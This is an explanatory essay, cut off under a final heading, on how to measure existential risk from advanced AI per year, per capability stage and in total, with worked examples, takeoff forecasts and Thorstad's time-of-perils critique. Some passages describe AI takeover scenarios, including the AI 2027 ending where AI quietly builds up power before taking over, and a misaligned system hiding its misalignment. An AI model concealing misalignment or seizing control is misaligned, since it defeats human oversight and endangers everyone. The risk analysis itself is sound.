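# Existential Risk per Year, per Capability Stage and in Total during the Transition to Advanced AI

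## Hazard rate, cumulative risk and capability stage

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Much of the current worry about such a catastrophe concerns the transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI systems go from doing part of people's skilled work to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all of it. People can estimate this risk per year, per step of progress in AI, or in total for the whole transition. These are different quantities, and which parts of the transition look more dangerous can depend on which one people use.

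The claim that risk is highest once AI is strongly superintelligent, meaning far better than any human at almost everything, could mean that a year at that stage is more dangerous than a year at an earlier one, that each further advance at that stage is more dangerous than the advances before it, or that a catastrophe, if one happens, will most probably happen then. A stage with a very high risk per year can add little to the total risk if it lasts only a few weeks, and a fairly mild stage can add a great deal if it lasts thirty years.

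### From a yearly hazard to a total

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Over a very short interval dt, the probability of catastrophe is about h × dt. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period, or the area under the curve of h against time t:

H = ∫ h dt

We can convert H to a probability by dividing the period into many tiny intervals of length dt. The chance of surviving each one is 1 − h dt. The chance of surviving them all, S, is the product of these factors, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink, so S = e^(−H). The cumulative risk, the probability that catastrophe happens at some point in the period, is therefore 1 − e^(−H).

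A hazard rate of 2% a year for 50 years shows why this matters. Adding the yearly figures gives 100%, which would make catastrophe certain. But 100% is the value of H, which is 1, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−1), about 63%. Imagine 1,000 copies of the world, each facing a 2% chance every year. Catastrophe ends 20 of them in the first year. In the second year it ends 2% of the remaining 980, a little under 20, and in the fiftieth only about 7, because by then so few worlds are left to lose. Some 364 come through. (That makes the risk nearly 64%, a shade above the formula's figure, because a 2% chance per whole year corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.0202.)

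When H is small, the correction hardly matters. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year: H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. When H is large, it far exceeds the probability. In Gan's main scenario, the hazard climbs to 1.20 a month, which is possible because it is a rate, not a probability. The rate need not last a full month, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour without driving for an hour. If a hazard of 1.20 a month does last one month, the probability is about 70%.

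Hazards add across stages but probabilities do not, so which stage contributes most to the total can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a transition has two stages, each with H = 0.69, so that a world entering either stage has a 50% chance of existential catastrophe during it. Together they give H = 1.39 and a cumulative risk of 75%. The first stage accounts for 50 percentage points of that risk and the second for only 25, because half the worlds never reach it. The first stage therefore contributes twice as much to the probability of catastrophe as seen from the start, even though the two stages have equal cumulative hazard.

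Usage also varies. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and survival, uses "cumulative risk" to mean H itself, which has no upper limit.

### When the catastrophe happens

A hazard rate describes an event that happens at a definite moment, and at most once. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the loss of human control over AI as "absorbing", the mathematical term for a state that a process never leaves once it has entered. The date of a sudden extinction is obvious. Most other cases can be dated either to when the outcome becomes irreversible or to when the harm shows, and the earlier date is better.

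In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, which makes its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. Everyone else keeps organising resistance and hoping, reasonably on their evidence, and may one day learn the truth. Greaves judges that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, not when people discovered it, though she grants that one could resist this verdict. For measuring hazard, however, the date of discovery seems to be of little use, because nothing changes then except what people know.

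The forecaster Kokotajlo applies the same thought to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), and rival developers will soon build and release their own. It is already too late, even though actual conquest might take years more. His test is whether people working to reduce AI risk can still do much about it. This differs slightly from whether the outcome is settled, because people who can no longer influence the outcome might still be lucky.

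Dating a catastrophe to when it becomes irreversible moves hazard to earlier capability stages. For example, a company might release a system that makes a later loss of control unavoidable, with the loss becoming visible only three years later, when AI is far more capable. The hazard then belongs to the stage when the system was released. Dating the catastrophe by its visible harm would make that stage look safe.

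The convention also excludes some terrible events from the count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophes from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and notes that describing how bad things are does not by itself establish that they are irreversible. For example, a world with ruined cities and only a tenth of its people left may still recover.

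A gradual catastrophe is hard to assign to one capability stage. Kokotajlo allows that humans might take several years to lose their influence over the future, or might already have begun to lose it. Greaves prefers a kind of definition that counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she regards either 90% or 50% as a reasonable reading of "large". A slow decline would reach the 50% threshold first, perhaps a whole stage before the 90% threshold. Hazard rates can't be used to decide between the thresholds, so the analyst has to choose one and use it consistently.

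### Counting by capability instead of by the calendar

A capability level, c, is a number for how advanced AI, or technology in general, is. In Gan's model, c runs from 0 (an AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an index of technology as a whole, which grows without limit. A capability stage is a range of levels that someone chooses to treat as one period.

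If capability keeps rising, the world passes each level exactly once, so one can add up the hazard level by level instead of month by month. The total is the same:

H = ∫ h dt = ∫ h(c) ÷ (dc/dt) dc

Here dc/dt is the speed of progress, and its reciprocal is the time spent per unit of capability. The cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all the levels. If AI takes three months to cross some range of levels and the hazard there is 0.02 a month, that range contributes 0.06. The hazard per capability step is h(c) ÷ (dc/dt). This is undefined during a complete pause, when dc/dt is zero, so the pause needs a separate term equal to its length multiplied by the hazard at the level where progress stopped.

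In Gan's scenario, the hazard rises much more per month than per unit of capability. The scenario covers 18 months and takes its 75% total probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan says the numbers illustrate that example's judgments and are not estimates. The hazard rate grows roughly 250-fold, from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 a month by the last day. But progress is also 28 times as fast by the end, so AI spends less time at each level and the hazard per unit of capability rises only ninefold. Most of the increase in the monthly rate therefore comes from faster progress. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard, H, falls in the upper half of the capability range, which AI passes through in the last three months.

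Unlike the other two measures, the per-step measure depends on the scale of c, which is arbitrary. Regrading Gan's index so that the final stretch counts as nine units instead of one would lower the hazard per unit there accordingly, without changing the actual risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly make a similar change when they count a "new technology" first as one unit on their index and then as a proportional increase in it, rewriting the hazard function to match. Such changes don't affect the cumulative hazard between two named milestones. A claim about the most dangerous step in AI progress therefore means little unless its author defines a step.

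The identity holds by definition, and h(c) is the hazard at the time the world passed level c on one particular path. The identity therefore doesn't imply that faster progress is safer. Doubling the speed of progress halves H if the hazard at each level stays the same, but H may not fall at all if the faster pace makes each level more dangerous.

### State risk and step risk

Whether speed matters in this way depends on the source of the danger. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum discussion site, credits the main distinction, between state risks and step risks, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. If we cannot deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one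 hits by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition. Suppose engineers launch a new kind of system once, and the outcome depends only on whether its design is sound. Taking a year over the launch instead of a day, with the same design, does not change the risk.

Both can be present together. Write s(c) for the state hazard per month at level c, and k(c) for the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Leaving aside the protection that safety research may provide, Gan's model then amounts to

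h = s(c) + k(c) × dc/dt

and the change of variable turns this into

H = ∫ s(c) ÷ (dc/dt) dc + ∫ k(c) dc

Speed appears in the first integral and has dropped out of the second. To see the effect, let AI cross one unit of capability with s = 0.01 a month and k = 0.1. If the crossing takes 20 months, the hazard rate is 0.015 a month and H is 0.30, a cumulative risk of 26%. If it takes 10 months, the hazard rate goes up, to 0.02 a month, while H falls to 0.20 and the cumulative risk to 18%. The faster path is worse in every month it lasts and better in total. (The example assumes that nobody uses the ten extra months to make anything safer, which is of course the usual reason for wanting them.)

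The share of AI risk that falls into each category is a matter of judgment. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. It also argues that since most existential risk is human-made, and human-made risks tend to be step risks, most existential risk must come from transitions. The second premise looks doubtful, because a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as a feature of a dangerous technological state, is human-made and stays dangerous for as long as people have it. Gan puts AI in both categories because a deployed model has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions, while training a stronger one carries a separate risk. His scenario assumes that the hazard is split evenly between the two.

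### The condition for long-run survival

H is finite over a transition that ends, but over an unlimited future it may grow without limit. Since S = e^(−H), the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if H stays finite. Any constant hazard, however small, makes H infinite. At 2% a year, the chance of lasting 500 years is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. Freezing technology at its present level would not avoid this if that level carries any hazard, because the freeze would make the hazard permanent. Anyone who thinks the hazard is high now and still hopes for a very long future therefore has to expect the hazard to fall towards zero, an expectation known as the time-of-perils hypothesis.

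*Survival Strategies* (2008) uses a simple series to show that such a fall can be enough. If each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's, the total hazard over an infinite future equals that of two and a half years at the initial rate. With an initial hazard of 2% per year, the total is H = 0.05, which gives a 95% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

However, the hazard rate has to fall fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a hazard that declines in proportion to 1/t still adds up to infinity, whereas one that declines as any higher power of 1/t does not. Even when the sum is infinite, and catastrophe therefore certain eventually, it can be very distant. If the hazard is 2% in year 1 and then shrinks as 1/t, the cumulative risk over the first million years is only about 24%. Whether the sum is finite determines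 risk in the long-run limit, but it is very little guide to risk over the coming century.

Natural hazards never reach zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts them below 1 in 870,000 a year and exclude them from their model, so "survival" there means escaping every human-made catastrophe until a natural one arrives. In his baseline, Gan stops counting risk when AI reaches the top of his index, because he assumes that an AI still under control at that point can help keep its successors safe. If a hazard of even 0.5% a year remained afterwards, it would add 0.5 to H every century.

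## A worked transition with three stages

Suppose that the transition to advanced AI has an early stage, a brief stage and a settled stage. The early stage lasts 10 years. AI transforms much of the economy without yet outperforming the best human experts, and the hazard rate is 2% a year. The brief stage lasts 6 months. AI surpasses those experts and becomes strongly superintelligent, and the hazard rate is 20% a year. In the settled stage, the hazard rate falls to 0.1% a year, and the example covers only the first 50 years. All of these numbers are illustrative rather than estimates.

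| Stage | Hazard rate | Length | H | Contribution to total risk | Fall in total risk if the stage had no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% a year | 10 years | 0.20 | 18.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Brief | 20% a year | 6 months | 0.10 | 7.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Settled | 0.1% a year | 50 years | 0.05 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| All three | | 60.5 years | 0.35 | 29.5 points | |

The cumulative hazards add up to 0.35, so the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.35), or 29.5%. If 1,000 worlds began the transition, catastrophe would end 181 of them in the early stage. The other 819 would enter the brief stage, where catastrophe would end 9.5% of them, or 78. Of the remaining 741, another 36 would end in catastrophe during the settled stage.

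A year in the brief stage is ten times as dangerous as a year in the early stage, but the brief stage contributes less than half as much to the total risk. Superintelligence has the highest risk per year in this transition, but a catastrophe would most probably happen during another stage.

### When the brief stage becomes the larger one

The brief stage has ten times the hazard rate of the early stage and a twentieth of its length, so it has half the cumulative hazard. If it lasted 12 months instead of 6, both stages would have a cumulative hazard of 0.20. The brief stage would still add less to the probability of catastrophe measured from the start (14.8 percentage points against 18.1), because in some worlds catastrophe happens before that stage begins. It would have to last about 15 months to add as much as the early stage.

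A higher hazard rate can have the same effect as a longer stage. At 40% a year, six months match the early stage's cumulative hazard. At a rate of 2 per year, six months give H = 1, and a world that enters the brief stage has a 63% chance of catastrophe before it ends. The stage would then contribute 52 percentage points, nearly three times as much as the ten years before it. Even a two-week stage would match the early stage if its hazard rate were 5.2 per year. Anyone who argues that superintelligence adds little risk because the world will pass through it quickly therefore also needs an upper limit on the hazard rate.

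### The same transition counted by capability

Now suppose that AI gains 4 units on some index of capability during the early stage and 10 units during the brief one. The hazard per unit is 0.20 ÷ 4 = 0.05 in the early stage and 0.10 ÷ 10 = 0.01 in the brief stage. The brief stage is therefore a fifth as dangerous as the early stage per unit of capability, although it is ten times as dangerous per year. The two measures rank the stages differently because capability rises by 20 units a year in the brief stage and by 0.4 in the early stage. If capability has stopped rising by the settled stage, that stage's hazard of 0.05 is added to the sum as a separate term, as with any pause.

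But the units are as arbitrary here as in Gan's index. If someone counts the brief stage's whole advance as one unit, its hazard per unit becomes 0.10, twice that of the early stage, and the apparent peak moves back to superintelligence, though the stage's H is still 0.10. In general, if a new index u is a rising function g(c) of the old one, the hazard per unit of u is the hazard per unit of c divided by the slope of g, because a steeper g spreads the same hazard over more units.

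Real indices leave the same freedom in choosing a scale. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Its forecasters treat the score as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. They put the score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Moving the zero point or changing the size of a point multiplies every stage's hazard per unit by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Dropping the logarithm multiplies each stage's hazard per unit by a different factor. If each unit in the example stands for a tenfold increase in effective compute, then in plain effective compute the brief stage is about ten billion times as wide as the early one, which makes its hazard per unit tiny.

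Another common measure of capability is the length of coding task that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that this length eventually reaches infinity, because AI will at some point outperform people at tasks of every length. The hazard per unit of task length would fall towards zero as that point approached, however dangerous each month was. That seems a good reason to give the hazard between named milestones instead.

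### Order, and the gain from making a stage safe

A stage's contribution to the total risk also depends on when it comes. The brief stage could not realistically come first, but if it did, it would contribute 9.5 percentage points instead of 7.8, and the early stage, now second, would contribute 16.4 instead of 18.1. The total would still be 29.5%, because the sum of the cumulative hazards is the same in any order.

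The last column of the table is more useful than the contributions for deciding what to work on. The early stage contributes 18.1 points to the total risk, but removing all its hazard lowers the total by only 15.6 points, because 25 of the 181 worlds in every 1,000 that it would have destroyed meet a catastrophe later. Removing the brief stage's hazard lowers the total by 7.4 points. For the settled stage, the reduction equals the contribution because no stage follows it in the example.

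The gap can be much larger. If the hazard rate in the brief stage is 2 per year, the early stage still contributes 18.1 percentage points to the total risk, but making it perfectly safe lowers the total by only 6.3 points, because most of the worlds this saves are then lost in the following six months.

Equal cuts in H reduce the total risk by the same amount, whichever stage they come from. In the original example, each of these changes lowers H by 0.05 and the total risk by 3.6 percentage points: ending all hazard in the settled stage, halving the hazard rate in the brief stage, or lowering the early stage's rate from 2% to 1.5% a year. Which change to pursue depends on which is easiest to achieve, and that can't be determined from the hazard rates alone.

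### How long such stages might last

The example's ranking depends heavily on how long each stage lasts, which researchers disagree about. Earlier writers on "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, mostly argued over whether it would be fast or slow. The AI Futures Project cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* for the fast side and Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* for the slow side. Christiano called a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen objects that this threshold is arbitrary and that people attach other assumptions to the word "slow", such as that AI will be easier to align. He would rather forecast the time between named milestones. He is surely right when the aim is to calculate cumulative hazard, because that requires multiplying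 a hazard rate by a length of time, and the time output takes to double doesn't show how long AI spends at any level of capability.

Forecasts of that kind now exist. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues from April 2025, put a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another. By December 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expected slower progress between these stages. The earlier model assumed that each doubling of the speed-up AI gives to AI research would take about 70% as long as the one before. In the later model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if AI improved only in research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Successive doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations.

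Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, adjusted the model's output using his judgment and gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three. An automated coder is an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. Superintelligence here means an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he put the median for the same transition at two years and the 80th percentile at ten years or a little more.

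Subtracting one published median date from another can give the wrong length for a stage. In that interview, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was 2032 and his median date for an AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything was 2035, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. It was not three years because the distributions have long tails, and the medians of such distributions do not add.

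Much of the disagreement over speed comes from different estimates of how quickly AI improves at research taste. In a comment on an AI Futures Project forecast, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo's settings gave one year from automated coder to superintelligence. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of this rate with Lifland's own lengthened the period to 1.75 years. There is little direct evidence on the rate, though Lifland has since raised his estimate after seeing a forthcoming evaluation, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

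The same update also gives reasons to doubt the very shortest takeoffs. The group had previously ignored the time developers need to retrain models with new algorithms, and including it made takeoff somewhat slower. One of the forecasters also suspected that real research has serial bottlenecks that the model leaves out, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a six-month minimum on the time from automated coder to expert-level AI. These forecasts all assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed it down would lengthen the stages.

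Economists and others have given reasons to expect an even longer passage. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models assume any number of extra researchers can be put to use at once, although some steps have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers, for example, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel, which better tools raise over time. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, progress explodes much as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automation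 will probably produce a technological explosion, but notes that its timing is hard to forecast because hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* stresses that improvements in software don't require new factories, so an advance driven by software alone could be especially rapid. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra as expecting technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of superhuman AI taking over invention. The article itself calls for harder thought about what building such technologies would take.

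It is instructive to put the two forecasters' durations into the example and keep its invented hazard rates. Start the early stage at the beginning of 2026 and end it at each man's median date for an automated coder, as given in the AXRP interview: 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2032 for Lifland. Then let the brief stage last as long as their median passage to superintelligence, one year and two years. (This is rough. The passage from automated coder begins somewhat before the example's brief stage, and subtracting today's date from a median date is cruder than a proper forecast of the stage.)

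| Durations from | Early stage | H | Brief stage | H | Total risk, with the settled stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10 years | 0.20 | 6 months | 0.10 | 29.5% |
| Kokotajlo | 3 years | 0.06 | 1 year | 0.20 | 26.7% |
| Lifland | 6 years | 0.12 | 2 years | 0.40 | 43.4% |

By both forecasters' estimates, the early stage lasts three times as long as the brief stage, but the brief stage still has more than three times the early stage's cumulative hazard. At these hazard rates, the early stage would have the larger cumulative hazard only if it lasted more than ten times as long as the brief stage.

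Uncertainty about the length of the brief stage also affects the risk. The tail of Lifland's estimate reaches ten years, and at 20% a year a decade would carry an 86% risk. In a simplified case, the stage has a four in five chance of lasting 6 months and a one in five chance of lasting 10 years. The total risk is then 25%, mostly from the long case. Using the median length, 6 months, underestimates it at 9.5%, while using the average length, 2.4 years, overestimates it at 38%. Anyone who uses a median duration should therefore check how much of the risk comes from the tail.

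A catastrophe can become irreversible years before it becomes visible. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but AI takes over openly only in 2030. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that the point of no return comes in late 2027, and that the AI spends the next two years building up factories and robots until it no longer needs people. If we date the catastrophe to when it becomes irreversible, it coincides with the arrival of superintelligence, and those two years add nothing to the hazard in that story.

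### Whether a slower passage would be safer

In the second table, Kokotajlo's quick transition comes out much safer than Lifland's slower one, although Kokotajlo believes nearly the opposite about speed. The table gives this result only because it holds the hazard rates fixed, whereas people who want a slower transition expect the extra time to lower them. In the example, lengthening the brief stage from 6 months to 12 reduces the total risk only if the average hazard rate during that stage falls below 10% a year.

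Part of the case for expecting a fall is that people don't speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If every historical process accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner. The hazard rate would rise and the time would shrink by the same factor, so H would stay the same. But human thought and many institutions keep their old pace. In the paper's thought experiment, which runs the twentieth century at ten times its speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

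This is a good reason to think that speed makes each crisis more dangerous. It doesn't show that a fast passage has a higher total risk, because it also leaves less time for other things to go wrong. The paper explicitly makes no claim that the accelerated decade would be worse than ordinary progress.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written in 2023, reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy at the time, without fully endorsing it. According to that reasoning, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate what they can already see. It may therefore be better to reach takeoff sooner if takeoff then lasts longer.

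In the example, moving six months from the early stage to the brief one lowers the early stage's H by only 0.01. The brief stage, now a year long, must therefore have an average hazard rate below 11% a year for the exchange to reduce total risk. The additional time would have to cut that stage's rate nearly in half. That is possible if researchers learn a great deal from experiments on powerful systems, but it is a strong requirement, and the value of a month of safety work is hard to know in advance. A reader of the 2023 post also questioned whether anyone can make the exchange, replying that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff.

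The other concern raised in the post was a hardware "overhang". If developers pause while computing power keeps growing, AI may advance faster once they resume. Another reader guessed that a pause adds six months at the current level and removes three months at a higher one. In the example, such a pause would add 0.01 to the early stage and cut the brief stage to three months. The total would still fall unless the rush raised the brief stage's rate above 36% a year, nearly double its original level. So an overhang counts against a pause only if a rushed takeoff is much more dangerous per month than an unhurried one, as many people believe.

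Kokotajlo is among them, yet he favours a long slowdown. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, he argues that a few months are too short to solve alignment, even with the help of expert-level AI. A misaligned system that understands its situation can hide its misalignment until it is too late, so developers lack the quick feedback that lets engineers fix most faults as they go. He also expects developers to have to halt several times, and perhaps restart training with a different design. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with a slowdown of roughly a decade, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. For a transition about ten times as long to carry less total risk, the average hazard rate has to fall by more than a factor of ten, so the benefit of a slowdown depends heavily on how people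 use the extra time.

He also accepts that a deal to slow down would create an overhang. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. He proposes arranging in advance to destroy data centres built after the deal, which would return the racers to roughly the speed they had when they stopped.

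## The time-of-perils model and its critics

The hazard rate in the settled stage of the worked transition is only 0.1% a year. If it stayed at that level, the risk would be nearly 10% per century, and humanity would last another thousand years on average. Surviving the transition to advanced AI would therefore do little for humanity's very long-run prospects unless the hazard later fell much further. The time-of-perils hypothesis is that the hazard will fall that much.

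### Sagan, Parfit and Ord

The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the pattern in *Pale Blue Dot* in the 1990s and supposed that it might occur on many worlds. Life evolves, intelligence follows, and intelligent beings then develop technology that almost at once gives them the means to destroy themselves. Some civilisations limit how they use it and survive the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan blamed the danger on a gap between power and wisdom. He also thought every surviving civilisation would have to spread into space to stay alive.

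In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of people, because it would also destroy the whole human future. He later discussed the idea that we live at the "hinge of history", an especially influential time. A century could be influential because it settles humanity's course, without being at all likely to end in extinction.

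Toby Ord, also a philosopher, brought these ideas together in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the risk over the coming century at one in six, but thinks humanity will very probably achieve a great future if it keeps its potential intact for long enough. He compares humanity to a young person who has not yet learned prudence and patience.

### What the future is worth under constant risk

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the hypothesis in most detail. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he examines the beliefs that existential risk is high, which he takes to mean about 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond that of fighting poverty or disease. These beliefs often go together, but he argues that the first undermines the second unless the time-of-perils hypothesis is true.

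He starts from a "Simple Model", which he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. The risk per century is always r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, and the chance of getting through i centuries is (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

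At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they are. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which comes to v ÷ r. The gain is

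fr × v ÷ r = fv

The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same half a century of human existence as halving a 2% risk. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before. The same effect appeared on a smaller scale in the worked transition, where many of the worlds saved from the early stage met a catastrophe later.

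Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might make reducing risk highly valuable again. If he measures the cut in percentage points instead of as a fraction, it is worth less when risk is high. Removing a tenth of a point is worth 0.005v at r = 20% and 0.5v at r = 0.2%. Letting later centuries become more valuable helps, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950v at r = 0.2% and 4.5v at r = 20%. Reducing risk in all future centuries is not enough either. At r = 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

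*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives a general reason for working with risk per century. At a constant risk r per century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, and a tiny change in cumulative risk can correspond to an enormous change in r. For example, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires r to be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimists' estimate for this century. Thorstad adds that people alive today can influence the risk in nearby centuries much more than the risk a thousand or a million centuries from now.

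This is a good objection to calculations that treat all future risk as something for the present generation to reduce. It has less force if most of the risk falls within the next few decades, because people alive now can then affect most of the cumulative risk. Which measure is more misleading therefore depends on whether the time-of-perils hypothesis is true.

### A perilous period followed by a safer one

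Thorstad models the hypothesis with two levels of risk. The risk per century is r for the first N centuries and r_l, the post-peril risk, in every century after that. A world that survives the perilous centuries has a future worth V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l) ÷ r_l, as in the Simple Model. The probability of surviving them is (1 − r)^N.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f again raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. The extra surviving worlds must still get through the other N − 1 perilous centuries before they are safe, and a fraction (1 − r)^(N − 1) of them do. The main part of the gain is therefore

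r(1 − r)^(N − 1) · f · V_SAFE

A second term, fv[1 − (1 − r)^N], represents value realised during the perils, but it cannot exceed fv. Thorstad calls the main part the "crucial factor", which is large only if the perils are short and the risk after them is very low.

The table shows the value of cutting existential risk by a tenth when that risk is 20% per century during the time of perils. The figures for cutting only this century's risk are Thorstad's. The final column applies his model to an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every perilous century.

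| Perilous centuries (N) | Total risk during the perils | This century only, r_l = 1% | This century only, r_l = 0.1% | This century only, r_l = 0.01% | Every perilous century, r_l = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1.6v | 16.0v | 160v | 32.4v |
| 5 | 67% | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v | 43.2v |
| 10 | 89% | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v | 30.4v |
| 20 | 99% | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v | 7.9v |
| 50 | 99.999% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.6v |

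(In the penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward*, the running text gives 160 centuries for N = 2 and a post-peril risk of 0.1%. The formula and the draft's own table both give 16. The figure of 160 belongs to a post-peril risk of 0.01%. The same slip appears in the first version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).)

A short time of perils also reverses Thorstad's finding about pessimism. For a given N, the crucial factor rises with r until r reaches 1 ÷ N, which is 20% for five perilous centuries, and then falls. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 16v to a pessimist who puts the present risk at 20%, about eight times what it is worth to someone who puts it at 2% (about 2v).

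### Length and total risk

Thorstad illustrates the effect of N by comparing two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so they should make a great effort to survive the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens, so they do better to enjoy the time that remains.

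But these cases differ in total risk as well as in length. The weekend carries a 36% chance of death, while the chance of surviving the year is far below one in a billion billion. A year with a total risk of 36% would be just as worth surviving as the weekend. Likewise, increasing the number of perilous centuries in the table from two to ten raises the total risk from 36% to 89%, because r stays at 20%. The increase also leaves a smaller share of the total risk in the present century, the only one that Thorstad's action affects.

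An action that lowers the hazard throughout the perils avoids this second effect. If H is the cumulative hazard of the perilous period, the chance of reaching safety is e^(−H), and lowering the hazard by a tenth throughout raises it to e^(−0.9H). The length of the period doesn't appear. With a total risk of 36%, H is 0.45, and the action raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to about 67%. This is so whether the perils last two centuries or ten years, at a rate of about 4.5% a year. (The perilous years themselves have some value, but it is negligible beside V_SAFE.)

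In the last column of the table, the action is worth more with five perilous centuries than with two. Its value is highest when H is about 1, which is a total risk of around 63%. When the total is much lower, there is little risk to remove, and when it is much higher, survival remains unlikely even after the action reduces the risk.

How long an action's effects last therefore matters as much as how long the perils last. Muñoz Morán has extended the model to include risks that vary over time and effects that persist for different periods. Thorstad's model uses periods of a century, which are coarse for AI. If the dangerous part of the transition takes a few decades, as forecasts of takeoff speed suggest, it fits into one period (N = 1). A 10% cut in a 20% risk is then worth 20v if the post-peril risk is 0.1%. In that case, most of the dispute is about the post-peril risk.

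### Whether growing wisdom would be enough

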